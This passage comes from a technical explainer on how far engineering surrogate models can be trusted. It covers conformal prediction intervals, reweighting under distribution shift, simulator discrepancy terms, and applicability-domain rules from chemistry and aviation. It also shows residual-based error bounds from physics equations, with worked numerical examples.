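With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so q is the 91st smallest error.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Random, independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. The coverage theorem then gives

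1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper bound also requires that no two errors are equal.

If all 101 cases are exchangeable, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The interval contains the true value when the new error is among the 91 smallest, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any quality of surrogate, though a bad surrogate gets wide intervals. On the four problems where Chin's ensembles covered 82% to 98%, the coverage of standard conformal intervals was within about half a percentage point of 90%.

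However, the 90.1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, and the engineer has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For k = 91 and n = 100, its standard deviation is

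√(91 × 10 / (101² × 102)) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and around a tenth give less than 86%. With 1,000 calibration cases the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest choosing a larger q, so that coverage reaches a stated minimum with a stated confidence. To be at least 95% confident of 90% coverage from 100 cases, an engineer would set q to the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This widens the interval, which seems worthwhile when a single surrogate will support many decisions.

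### Average coverage and coverage at a given input

The theorem also guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. Suppose a surrogate predicts the temperature across a metal plate, with small errors over most of the plate and large errors in the tenth nearest a heat source. Its 90% intervals could contain the true temperature everywhere except in that tenth and still have 90% coverage on average. An engineer who wants to know whether the hottest component will fail needs the intervals to be right near the source, where they would always be wrong.

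In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, Chin pooled the errors from all points of a 32 × 32 grid to find one value of q, and stated that the guarantee holds at each location. But pooling can control only the average over locations. Neighbouring points in one simulation also tend to have similar errors, so the 204,800 grid points from 200 simulations provide far less evidence than 204,800 independent points would.

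Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage at every input. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at each input for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because no calibration case will have exactly the same input as the new case. Without a limit on how quickly errors change between inputs, the calibration errors don't bound the error at the new input.

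Engineers can get a guarantee for each of a few groups chosen in advance, such as regions of an aircraft's surface, by calibrating each group separately. But 1,000 calibration cases divided among ten regions leave 100 per region, so coverage in each region again varies by 3 points. Engineers can also divide each error by a local estimate of uncertainty, such as the dropout variance or a physical residual (covered in a later section). The intervals then widen where that estimate is high. The average guarantee still holds, but coverage can become more even only if the estimate is larger where the errors are larger.

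### When the conditions change

New cases are often not exchangeable with the calibration cases. An engineer may calibrate a surrogate on one family of wings and use it on another, or an optimiser may search for designs unlike any in the calibration set. Coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

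new coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV.

If 5% of the new cases are of a kind that never occurred before and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.05, so 90% intervals still have at least 85% coverage. If 95% are of an unseen kind, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any coverage.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how reweighting can correct for a shift in the mix of inputs when the relation between input and output stays the same. Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration wings fly at lower Mach numbers and have errors below 2 counts of drag, while the other 20 fly at higher Mach numbers and have errors spread evenly between 2 and 12 counts. The unweighted 90% interval is then about ±7 counts. If half the wings in a new project fly at the higher Mach numbers, this interval will cover only about 75% of the project's wings.

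The engineer can correct this by weighting each calibration case by its probability in the new project divided by its probability in the calibration set. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a lower Mach number and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a higher one. Taking the 90% point of the weighted errors gives an interval of about ±10 counts, which restores the coverage. The 100 weighted cases carry roughly as much information as 64 unweighted ones, so the interval's width varies more from one calibration set to another.

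To weight the calibration cases, the engineer must know how likely each input is in the new use relative to the calibration set. This ratio is easy to calculate for two groups with known shares, but for a wing described by dozens of numbers the engineer has to estimate it and may get it wrong. There must also be calibration cases wherever the new cases occur, so weighting wings at Mach 0.75 to 0.90 cannot produce an interval for Mach 0.95.

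Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between input and output changes, and a theorem that Chin had to withdraw shows how easy this is to miss. *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier* concerns chains of surrogates, where one network predicts a temperature field and the next uses it to predict how a structure deforms. Engineers calibrate the structural network on true temperatures but give it predicted ones in use. In the June 2026 version, Chin claimed that coverage would fall by no more than the total variation distance between the true and predicted inputs.

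The corrected version of September 2026 includes a counterexample. Suppose the true upstream value x is uniform between 1 and 2, the right downstream answer is x, and the upstream surrogate predicts 3 − x. Its predictions are also uniform between 1 and 2, so the two input distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero. But when x is 1.2, the downstream network receives 1.8 and returns 1.8. If that network made no errors on the calibration data, its intervals would have zero width and would almost never contain the right answer, so coverage would fall to zero. Reweighting would change nothing, because every case would get a weight of 1.

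Chin had also claimed that a small upstream prediction error would keep the total variation distance small. A second counterexample refutes this by comparing a flat probability density with a rippled one. As the ripples become finer, probability has to move less far to turn one density into the other, but the total variation distance between them stays the same.

The corrected theorem bounds the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs. To do so, it adds the condition that the distribution of downstream outputs changes only gradually, in total variation, as the upstream value changes. This condition is hard to meet. If the downstream stage is a deterministic simulation with no other varying inputs, two slightly different temperature fields that give slightly different deformations have output distributions at a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. The condition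 then fails, however accurate the upstream surrogate is.

Chin's experiment suggests that a surrogate's intervals can be seriously unreliable in practice when its inputs come from another surrogate. The structural network's intervals contained the true value in 84.9% of cases when it received true temperatures, but in only 26.7% when it received the thermal network's predictions. In an earlier test, adding random noise of about the same size as the thermal network's errors reduced coverage by only 5.7 percentage points. Random noise does not reproduce the way real errors cluster in particular places.

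### The gap between the simulator and reality

Intervals calibrated on simulator runs describe how far the surrogate may be from the simulator. To include the simulator's own error, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that modellers add a discrepancy term. In the notation of Collins and colleagues, a measurement z made under conditions x is

z(x) = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where y is the simulator's output, θ stands for its unknown parameters, δ(x) is the discrepancy between the simulator and the real system, and ε is measurement error. Modellers usually give δ a Gaussian process prior and estimate it together with θ. The correction that Kulkarni and colleagues fitted to their wind-tunnel data plays a similar role.

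This works well within the range of the measurements, and Collins and colleagues report that many still consider it the best approach for interpolation. But a change in δ can offset a change in θ. Suppose a simulator predicts that a beam under a load of x tonnes bends by θx millimetres. The real beam softens as it bends, so it bends by 2x + 0.5x² millimetres. Engineers have measurements for loads between 1 and 2 tonnes. They could explain these with θ = 2 and a discrepancy δ that rises from 0.5 to 2 mm, or with θ = 3.5 and a discrepancy that stays at about −1 mm. Both fit the measurements perfectly, and more measurements in the same range would not show which is right.

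At 10 tonnes, the two explanations give very different predictions. A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data, so if δ has a prior mean of zero and a length scale of about 1 tonne, the estimate of δ at 10 tonnes is almost exactly zero. The predicted deflection is then 20 mm with θ = 2 or 35 mm with θ = 3.5, while the real beam would bend by 70 mm. If the prior standard deviation of δ is 2 mm, the 95% interval is about ±4 mm around either prediction. That width comes from the modeller's prior, because the measurements don't constrain the discrepancy at 10 tonnes.

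Modellers can reduce the ambiguity by using what they know about the simulator's faults. Collins and colleagues mention requiring the discrepancy to be positive or to change in only one direction, and measuring several outputs. An engineer who knows that the beam softens could require δ to increase with load, which would rule out θ = 3.5. This requirement would still not determine how fast δ grows beyond 2 tonnes, and a forecast of ice loss in 2100 has the same weakness.

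### Errors in rare cases

Engineers often use surrogates to estimate the probability that a part will fail, and that probability depends on rare cases. Ignoring the surrogate's uncertainty can make the part look safer than it is, as Tootchi and Du (2025) explain in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*. If a part fails when its safety margin drops to zero, and a Gaussian process gives the margin a mean μ(X) and a standard deviation σ(X) under random operating conditions X, then

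probability of failure = average over X of Φ(−μ(X)/σ(X)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the predicted margin varies with the load, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the surrogate were exact, the probability of failure would be Φ(−3), or 0.13%. If the surrogate's own standard deviation, σ(X), is 0.75, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and the probability of failure rises about sixfold to Φ(−2.4), or 0.82%. This calculation depends on an accurate σ(X), but the training data usually contain the fewest examples of the conditions that cause failure.

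In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) measured how large errors become in such conditions. They simulated the temperature of a two-dimensional region with a heat source controlled by four random numbers. They trained three kinds of network on up to 400 simulations and tested them on 1,500 others from the same distribution. For the best network, a physics-informed one, the worst error on an extrapolated case was 15.6 times the mean error.

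This was hard to see from average scores. One of the other networks, a DeepONet (a type of neural operator), had a mean relative error of 0.56%, in line with published results for a similar problem, but its worst error was 211 K, about half of the 409 K temperature range. The physics-informed network's worst error on the same problem was 29 K, or 7% of the range. Only 12 of its 1,500 test cases had an error above 4%, so a band of ±4% would have had 99.2% coverage, a figure that doesn't reflect how far outside the band those 12 errors fell.

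The largest errors came from cases hotter than any in the training data. In one of them, the true peak was 783 K, 17 K above the hottest training case, but the network's prediction was only 5.7 K beyond its training range. Giving extra weight to extreme cases during training didn't solve the problem. With 200 training cases, it reduced the worst training error from 16 to 7 K but raised the worst test error from 77 to 97 K. Accuracy hardly changed when Wade and Teferra repeated the training from several random starts. This suggests that the members of an ensemble, which they didn't test, might all have underestimated the same peaks.

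Wade and Teferra compared two ways of flagging such cases without running the simulator. One checks whether the four inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Many cases outside the hull had small errors. The other checks whether the predicted peak temperature is higher than any the network predicted for its training data, and it consistently identified the cases with the largest errors. This second check takes almost no extra computation, but it relies on the same network that underestimates extreme peaks. It would miss a case if the network underestimated the peak so much that the prediction fell within the range of its predictions for the training data.

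## How do engineers draw the limits within which a surrogate can be trusted?

Wade and Teferra's two warning checks were attempts to tell, without running the simulator, whether a particular prediction could be trusted. Engineers have many rules for this. Most accept a prediction if the new input is similar enough to the training inputs. Such a rule is an estimate of the surrogate's domain of validity. The rules use different measures of similarity, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

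### Ranges and hulls

The simplest rule accepts an input x if every component xⱼ lies within its range in the training data:

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ for every j.

The ranges of the simulated inputs form a box, which is easy to state and check but includes combinations that nobody has simulated. An airliner flies at high angles of attack when it is slow and at low angles when it is fast, so a team might simulate a wing at Mach 0.3 with angles of 2° and 12°, but at Mach 0.85 with an angle of 2° only. The box would still include Mach 0.85 at 12°, even though the flow would probably separate from the wing and none of the three simulations resembles that case.

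The convex hull of the three cases is a triangle, which leaves that corner out. In general, a new input z is inside the hull if there are weights yᵢ such that

z = Σ yᵢxᵢ, with Σ yᵢ = 1 and every yᵢ ≥ 0.

Mach 0.575 at 7° passes, with a weight of one half on each of the two outer cases. Mach 0.85 at 12° fails because no set of weights works. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) explains that a linear program can search for the weights quickly, without computing the hull's faces.

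The convex hull of the training data can include regions with no data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training points that lie on a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle. The hull can also be too strict. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to training points, than in a sparse region inside it.

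### Distance from the training data

A distance rule can detect such gaps. The engineer rescales each input to have a standard deviation of 1, so that degrees don't outweigh Mach numbers, and averages the distances from x to its k nearest training points x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x₍ᵢ₎‖.

If the training points lie on a circle of radius 1, the center is a distance of 1 from all of them, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it. With k = 1, however, a single stray training case, such as a simulation that failed to converge, is enough to make the rule accept the points around it. The rule also weights all input variables equally, even those that hardly affect the output.

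Someone has to choose how far from the training data a surrogate can be trusted. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, give each training point its own distance threshold, to allow for unevenly spread data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes a method from map-making that takes the threshold from cross-validation. If the held-out cases were at most 0.3 from the data used for fitting, the measured accuracy applies only to new cases within 0.3. Random cross-validation holds out cases very close to the rest, so its high score applies only to a small area. I think tests should determine the limit in this way for any surrogate.

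The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far x is from the mean m of the training inputs, allowing for inputs that vary together:

D(x)² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m),

where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Suppose two rescaled inputs have a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. But D is 2.1 for the first point, which follows the trend, and 8.9 for the second, which breaks it.

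Chemists often use a measure closely related to D² called leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where each row of X is a training case. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* combines the box with a leverage limit of 3(p + 1)/n, for p inputs and n training cases. Both D and leverage work best when the data form a single cloud. If a team has simulated slender wings and stubby wings but nothing in between, the average wing has a D of zero, the best possible score, even though it resembles none of the training data.

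### Density, and a worked method

A kernel density estimate places a small bump K of width h on each of the n training points and adds them up. With d inputs, the density at x is

f(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The density is high where training points are crowded and low in gaps, whatever the shape of the data. But it doesn't account for some regions needing more data than others. A few simulations may be enough where lift rises steadily with angle of attack, while dozens may be too few around the angle where the flow separates. A density rule could reject good predictions in the first region and accept bad ones in the second.

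Schultz and colleagues turned density into a general method for models of material properties. They rescale the density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d(x) = 1 − f(x) / (highest density at any training point).

They use the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − u² for distances u below one bandwidth and zero beyond that. Suppose a surrogate has one input, training points at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a bandwidth of 1. The kernels add up to 2.5 at the middle point and to 0.75 at x = 1.5, so the dissimilarity at 1.5 is 1 − 0.75/2.5 = 0.7. From x = 2 onwards, the dissimilarity is exactly 1.

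To find out how much dissimilarity is too much, Schultz and colleagues needed examples of good and bad predictions. They held out random fifths of the data, and also whole clusters of similar cases, so that some test cases would be unfamiliar. They counted a prediction as in domain if its error was smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training outputs, which is the typical error of a naive model that always predicts the training mean.

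The last step is to choose a cutoff and accept predictions with a lower dissimilarity. *Precision* is the share of accepted predictions that are in domain, and *recall* is the share of in-domain predictions that the rule accepts. Schultz and colleagues chose the cutoff with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They tested the method on five datasets with four types of model. The results for one type, random forests, were:

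| Dataset | Share of all predictions in domain | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic (Friedman) data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Strength of steel | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Superconductor critical temperature | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The method worked very well on the diffusion data. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 430 would have large errors, and the rule would reject roughly 409 of those, along with 63 good ones. In the last three rows, though, recall is 1 and precision is no higher than the overall share of predictions in domain, so a rule that accepted every prediction would do equally well. The same is true of 7 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, even though their F1 scores can look good (0.77 for the superconductors).

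Dissimilarity was still informative in those cases. In all 20 combinations, ranking predictions by dissimilarity gave better precision on average than accepting every prediction, so a stricter cutoff could have raised precision but lowered recall somewhat.

The method did better at predicting the average error of a group. Schultz and colleagues sorted the held-out predictions into ten groups by dissimilarity and compared each group's root-mean-square error with the standard deviation of the training outputs. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single dissimilarity cutoff perfectly separated the good groups from the bad ones. But they chose each cutoff using the same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. Dissimilarity was worse at identifying where the model's own uncertainty estimates were unreliable, with an F1 score above 0.7 in 11 of the 20 combinations.

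Beating the mean is also a low standard, because a group passes if its R² is just above zero. The wing network of Kulkarni and colleagues, by comparison, had an R² above 0.99. When Schultz and colleagues cut the allowed error on the synthetic data to a quarter of its original value, precision was 0.97 and recall fell to 0.73. When they cut it to a hundredth, precision fell to 0.19. An engineer who needs errors of a few per cent should therefore use that tolerance to set the cutoff, and may find that density can't separate the good predictions from the bad.

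The method also needs enough bad predictions to set a useful cutoff. When Schultz and colleagues used data without distinct clusters, even the held-out cases resembled the training data, so the model made too few bad predictions.

Later work has mostly extended the idea. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, applied an earlier version to 33 material properties, but caution that they have validated it only for tabular inputs. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses it as a guardrail in a search for new materials. For models of the forces between atoms, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that a different density estimate, based on nearest neighbours,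 tracked the errors and closely matched the disagreement among models in an ensemble.

A density or distance score depends only on the training inputs, so two surrogates trained on the same data get the same score for a new case, even though one may be less reliable there. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) compares two models that predict how far the buckling load of a thin shell falls below its theoretical value. The hybrid model's errors were less sensitive to sparse data than those of a random forest, which more often overestimated the shell's strength.

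### What happens with many inputs

All of these rules become harder to use as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each of d independent inputs falls within its permitted range 95% of the time. The probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵈ, which is 60% for d = 10 and 0.6% for d = 100. With 100 inputs, a typical new case falls outside about five of the ranges, perhaps by very little. To accept 95% of cases, the engineer would have to widen every range until it contained 99.95% of that input's values.

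Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are about 14 apart and nearly all pairs are between 11 and 17 apart, so the nearest training point is not much closer than the farthest. Density estimates also get worse, although Schultz and colleagues found only a modest loss. Their F1 score on the diffusion data was about 0.09 lower with larger sets of up to 1,000 inputs than with 25 or 50.

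The hull fails most completely. If there are more inputs than training cases, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never lie exactly on it. Having more cases than inputs doesn't help much. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost sure to fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

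2^(d/2) / d.

For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues show that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, but this doesn't help if the data curve, because a single curve that winds through 100 dimensions can count as 100-dimensional. They also tested the 512 internal features that a trained image network computes. With 10 features picked at random, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

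They conclude that deployed networks almost always extrapolate in this geometric sense, and that extrapolation can't be a sign of poor accuracy because many of these networks perform extremely well. This is a good argument against using the hull as a limit when a model has many input variables, because if nearly every case is outside the hull, being outside doesn't distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

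The argument does not imply that a network will be accurate far from its data. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were outside the hull without being out of distribution. A photograph taken in fog or an X-ray would also be outside the hull, and the result gives no reason to expect the same accuracy on those. (Errors measured under such changes are the subject of a later section.)

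Barbiero and colleagues seem to disagree, since their tests on 109 datasets found the hull useful for assessing how well classifiers generalise. But many datasets have few enough input variables for some test points to fall inside the hull, and Barbiero and colleagues agree that it is useless when input variables outnumber cases. Even with few input variables, the hull is only a rough guide, as Wade and Teferra found with four.

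### Fewer inputs and dimensionless groups

Engineers try to describe each case with a few numbers that matter physically. The airfoil network of Kirsch and colleagues had only two inputs, Reynolds number and angle of attack, so they could plot its training domain in two dimensions. Jacobs and colleagues usually keep the 25 most useful of several hundred material features. Before estimating density, Willimetz and Grajciar (*A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025) compress their inputs with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most.

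Compression can hide an important change. If every training wing had a smooth surface, the analysis would discard roughness because it did not vary. A wing covered in ice could then appear similar to the training wings.

Dimensional analysis is a safer way to reduce the number of inputs, because it relies on physics instead of on the variation in one dataset. Suppose the drag on a smooth body of fixed shape depends only on its length L, its speed V, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the fluid. The result can't depend on whether someone measures in metres or feet. It follows that the drag coefficient, which is drag divided by ½ρV²L², depends only on one combination of the four inputs, the Reynolds number:

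Re = ρVL/μ.

By the Buckingham π theorem, a relation among n physical quantities involving k independent units reduces to a relation among n − k dimensionless groups. Here, five quantities, including drag, and three units (mass, length and time) leave two groups.

A limit on Reynolds number avoids errors that come from drawing a box around the raw inputs. Suppose a team has tested a 0.5-metre body in air at 40 metres per second and a 2-metre body at 10, both at a Reynolds number of about 1.3 million. A 2-metre body at 40 metres per second is inside the box, but its Reynolds number is 5.3 million, four times that of the tests. A 1-metre body moving through water at 1.3 metres per second is far outside the box for speed, density and viscosity, but it has the same Reynolds number as the tests and therefore the same drag coefficient.

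This works only if the list of quantities is complete. The Mach number also matters near the speed of sound, and the waves a body makes matter when it is close to the water's surface. The groups can also mark where the physics changes. For example, a smooth flow becomes turbulent within some range of Reynolds numbers. A surrogate with training data on both sides of such a change may still be inaccurate in between.

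### Falling back to the reference model

When an input is outside the limits, the safest response is usually to run the reference model instead. The engineer then loses some of the speed that was the reason for building the surrogate. If a share r of inputs goes back to the solver, and the surrogate takes a fraction c of the solver's time, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (r + c).

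Even with DD-RNO's 10,000-fold speed-up, the job is only about 10 times faster if 10% of cases go back to the solver. If 40% do, as in the example with ten independent ranges, it is 2.5 times faster. Overly strict limits can therefore make a surrogate pointless. But each fallback run provides a new training case, so the domain can grow where people use the model.

Falling back also requires a reference model that works beyond the limit. Some of Kirsch and colleagues' simulations failed to converge at angles steeper than 10°, so an engineer would need a different solver or a wind tunnel for those angles. Falling back also doesn't correct bad predictions inside the limits, so running the reference model on the cases a decision will depend on is a sensible precaution even when all of them are in domain. Jacobs and colleagues mention a search for solar-cell materials in which researchers screened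 candidates with a learned model and then checked selected ones with quantum-mechanical calculations.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and they call the range within which a model is valid its *applicability domain*. *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* notes that OECD regulatory guidelines recommend clearly defining this domain for every QSAR model. According to the definition in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding*, chemists should ideally use a model only within its domain, "by interpolation not extrapolation".

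The principle doesn't specify a method, and none is universally accepted. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, offers 11 methods. The choice affects how useful a model is. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, hull and density rules excluded the most compounds. In the plasma-protein study that cites the OECD, four rules each excluded one to three of 42 test compounds, and the model still predicted the unusual compounds well.

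Many developers don't state a domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, or about 37%.

### The operational design domain in aviation

The equivalent in aviation is the *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from self-driving cars. It lists the conditions in which a learned component should work. Torens and Gupta (2025) give altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area as possible parameters, and daytime flight between 10 am and 2 pm as an example of a limit. An ODD can also record how the parameters depend on each other, which helps engineers exclude combinations of values that have no data even though each value is within its own range.

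Chemists often work out a model's domain from data they already have, whereas an aircraft developer declares the operational design domain (ODD) and then has to show that the evidence covers it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for complete coverage in its guidance. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that this is difficult when there are many parameters. If a developer divides each parameter into ten intervals, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. Ruling out impossible combinations, such as snow at 35°C, reduces the number but may still leave far too many to test.

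Torens and Gupta say that certification guidance also requires monitoring the conditions during operation. In flight there is rarely time to run a slow reference model, so a different fallback would be needed, such as a conventional system or the crew.

In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain", and suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for. The European rules are still unfinished. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, but by September it had yet to publish its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft extending its wider AI guidance to reinforcement learning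 and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

The industry's standard for developing learned components, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. The first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to the slides, the first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It would also exclude any function that needs an assurance level above the middle of aviation's five, so developers could not use it for a component whose failure might be catastrophic, however carefully they had drawn its ODD.

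## What can physics checks show when the right answer is unknown?

The rules for drawing a surrogate's domain of validity mostly compare new inputs with old ones. Engineers who know the equation that governs a system can also check the output, by substituting the prediction into the equation and calculating how far apart the two sides are. This requires no measurements of the real system and no simulator runs, so they can do it even for conditions that nobody has simulated. How much the difference between the two sides reveals about the size of the prediction's error depends on the equation.

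### Computing a residual

Consider the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u equal to zero at both ends. Here u could be the steady temperature along a rod with its ends in ice water, and f the heat supplied at each point. If a surrogate predicts v, its residual is

r(x) = −v″(x) − f(x).

The engineer can compute the residual without knowing the true temperature u, because the heat supply f is an input and v″ comes from the surrogate's own output. If the surrogate is a smooth function of x, as most physics-informed networks are, software can differentiate it exactly. If it gives values on a grid, the engineer can use the same difference formula as a solver. Suppose the predictions at three neighbouring points, spaced 0.1 apart, are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.38. Then v″ is about (0.30 − 0.70 + 0.38)/0.1² = −2. If f is 1.9 at the middle point, the residual there is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1.

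Differentiating twice magnifies small irregularities, so raising the middle prediction by 0.001 would triple this residual to 0.3. A residual computed on a grid also includes the error of the difference formula, so even a perfect prediction would usually have a nonzero residual.

### From the residual to the error

Write e = v − u for the error. Subtracting the true equation from the surrogate's gives −e″ = r, and e is zero at both ends if the surrogate gets the ends right. Multiplying by e and integrating by parts gives

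∫ (e′)² dx = ∫ r e dx.

Let ‖e‖ be the root-mean-square size of e over the interval. The right-hand side is at most ‖r‖ ‖e‖. A function that is zero at both ends can't be large without also being steep, and the left-hand side is therefore at least π²‖e‖². It follows that

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / π².

A residual of 0.01 therefore guarantees an error of at most about 0.001.

Adding one term changes the equation to −u″ − k²u = f, with k² = π² − 0.01. This could describe a string shaken at very nearly its natural frequency. An error with the shape sin(nπx) leaves a residual of the same shape, multiplied by n²π² − k². For n = 1 that factor is only 0.01. The table shows how large an error of each shape could be if the residual is 0.01.

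| Shape of the error | Error for −u″ = f | Error for −u″ − k²u = f |
|---|---|---|
| sin(πx) | 0.001 | 1 |
| sin(2πx) | 0.00025 | 0.00034 |
| sin(10πx) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the second equation, a residual of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 or an error of 0.00001. The guarantee has to hold for the worst shape of residual, so it is ‖e‖ ≤ 100‖r‖. An engineer could find the actual error by solving −e″ − k²e = r, but that is as much work as solving the original problem.

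The factors 1/π² and 100 are *stability constants*. They are derived from the equation and its boundary conditions, and testing the network would not reveal them. If k² were exactly π², no finite constant would exist, because adding any multiple of sin(πx) to a solution gives another solution.

The boundary conditions need their own check. A prediction that is too high by 0.5 everywhere has a residual of zero in the first equation, because adding a constant doesn't change v″, so the error can be detected only from the values at the two ends.

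The last row of the table shows that a residual can also look alarming when the error is tiny. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, avoid this by measuring the residual in a "dual norm", which gives less weight to fine ripples. They measure the error in a norm that counts its slope as well as its height. The bound then works in both directions:

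c × residual ≤ error ≤ C × residual.

An engineer can use the lower bound to reject a bad prediction with certainty and the upper bound to accept a good one. The dual norm is hard to compute on a complicated shape, so Ernst and colleagues compute it on simpler shapes inside and around the original. This calculation requires only the network's predictions at chosen points.

All these bounds compare the prediction with the exact solution of the equation, so they belong to verification. If the real rod conducts heat unevenly and the equation leaves this out, a surrogate with zero residual will still predict the wrong temperature.

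### Certified error bounds

Developers usually compute residuals at a finite number of points, and a network can satisfy the equation at those points but not between them. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example for the equation u(x) = 0. The function in the example is zero at every check point, but rises steeply to 1 just after each one and drops back just before the next. However many check points there are, the residual at each is zero and the function's largest error is 1.

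One remedy is to limit how fast the residual can change. Suppose the points are 0.002 apart, the residual is at most 0.01 at each of them, and it can't change by more than 5 per unit of length. Everywhere between two points is within 0.001 of the nearer one, so the residual is at most 0.01 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.015 anywhere.

The other remedy is to bound the residual over the whole domain. Verification software divides the domain into small cells and works out, layer by layer, the range of values that the network and its derivatives can take in each cell. For instance, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.1 and 0.2 and b between 0.3 and 0.4, its output must lie between −0.2 and 0.1. These ranges may be wider than necessary, but they include every possible value. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest error is then at most the stability constant times the certified bound on the residual.

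They applied this to networks that had each learned the solution of a single problem. For a two-dimensional version of the rod equation, known as Poisson's equation, the certified residual was 0.0321 and the error at the boundary was at most 0.00002. The stability constant for the largest error on a unit square is 1/8, so the bound is 0.0321/8 + 0.00002 = 0.0040. The actual error was 0.0018. For a vibrating string, a stretched elastic sheet and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixtures separate, the bounds were less than twice the actual errors. The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, an ordinary differential equation: about 50 times the actual error in the mildest case and 190 times in the most difficult one.

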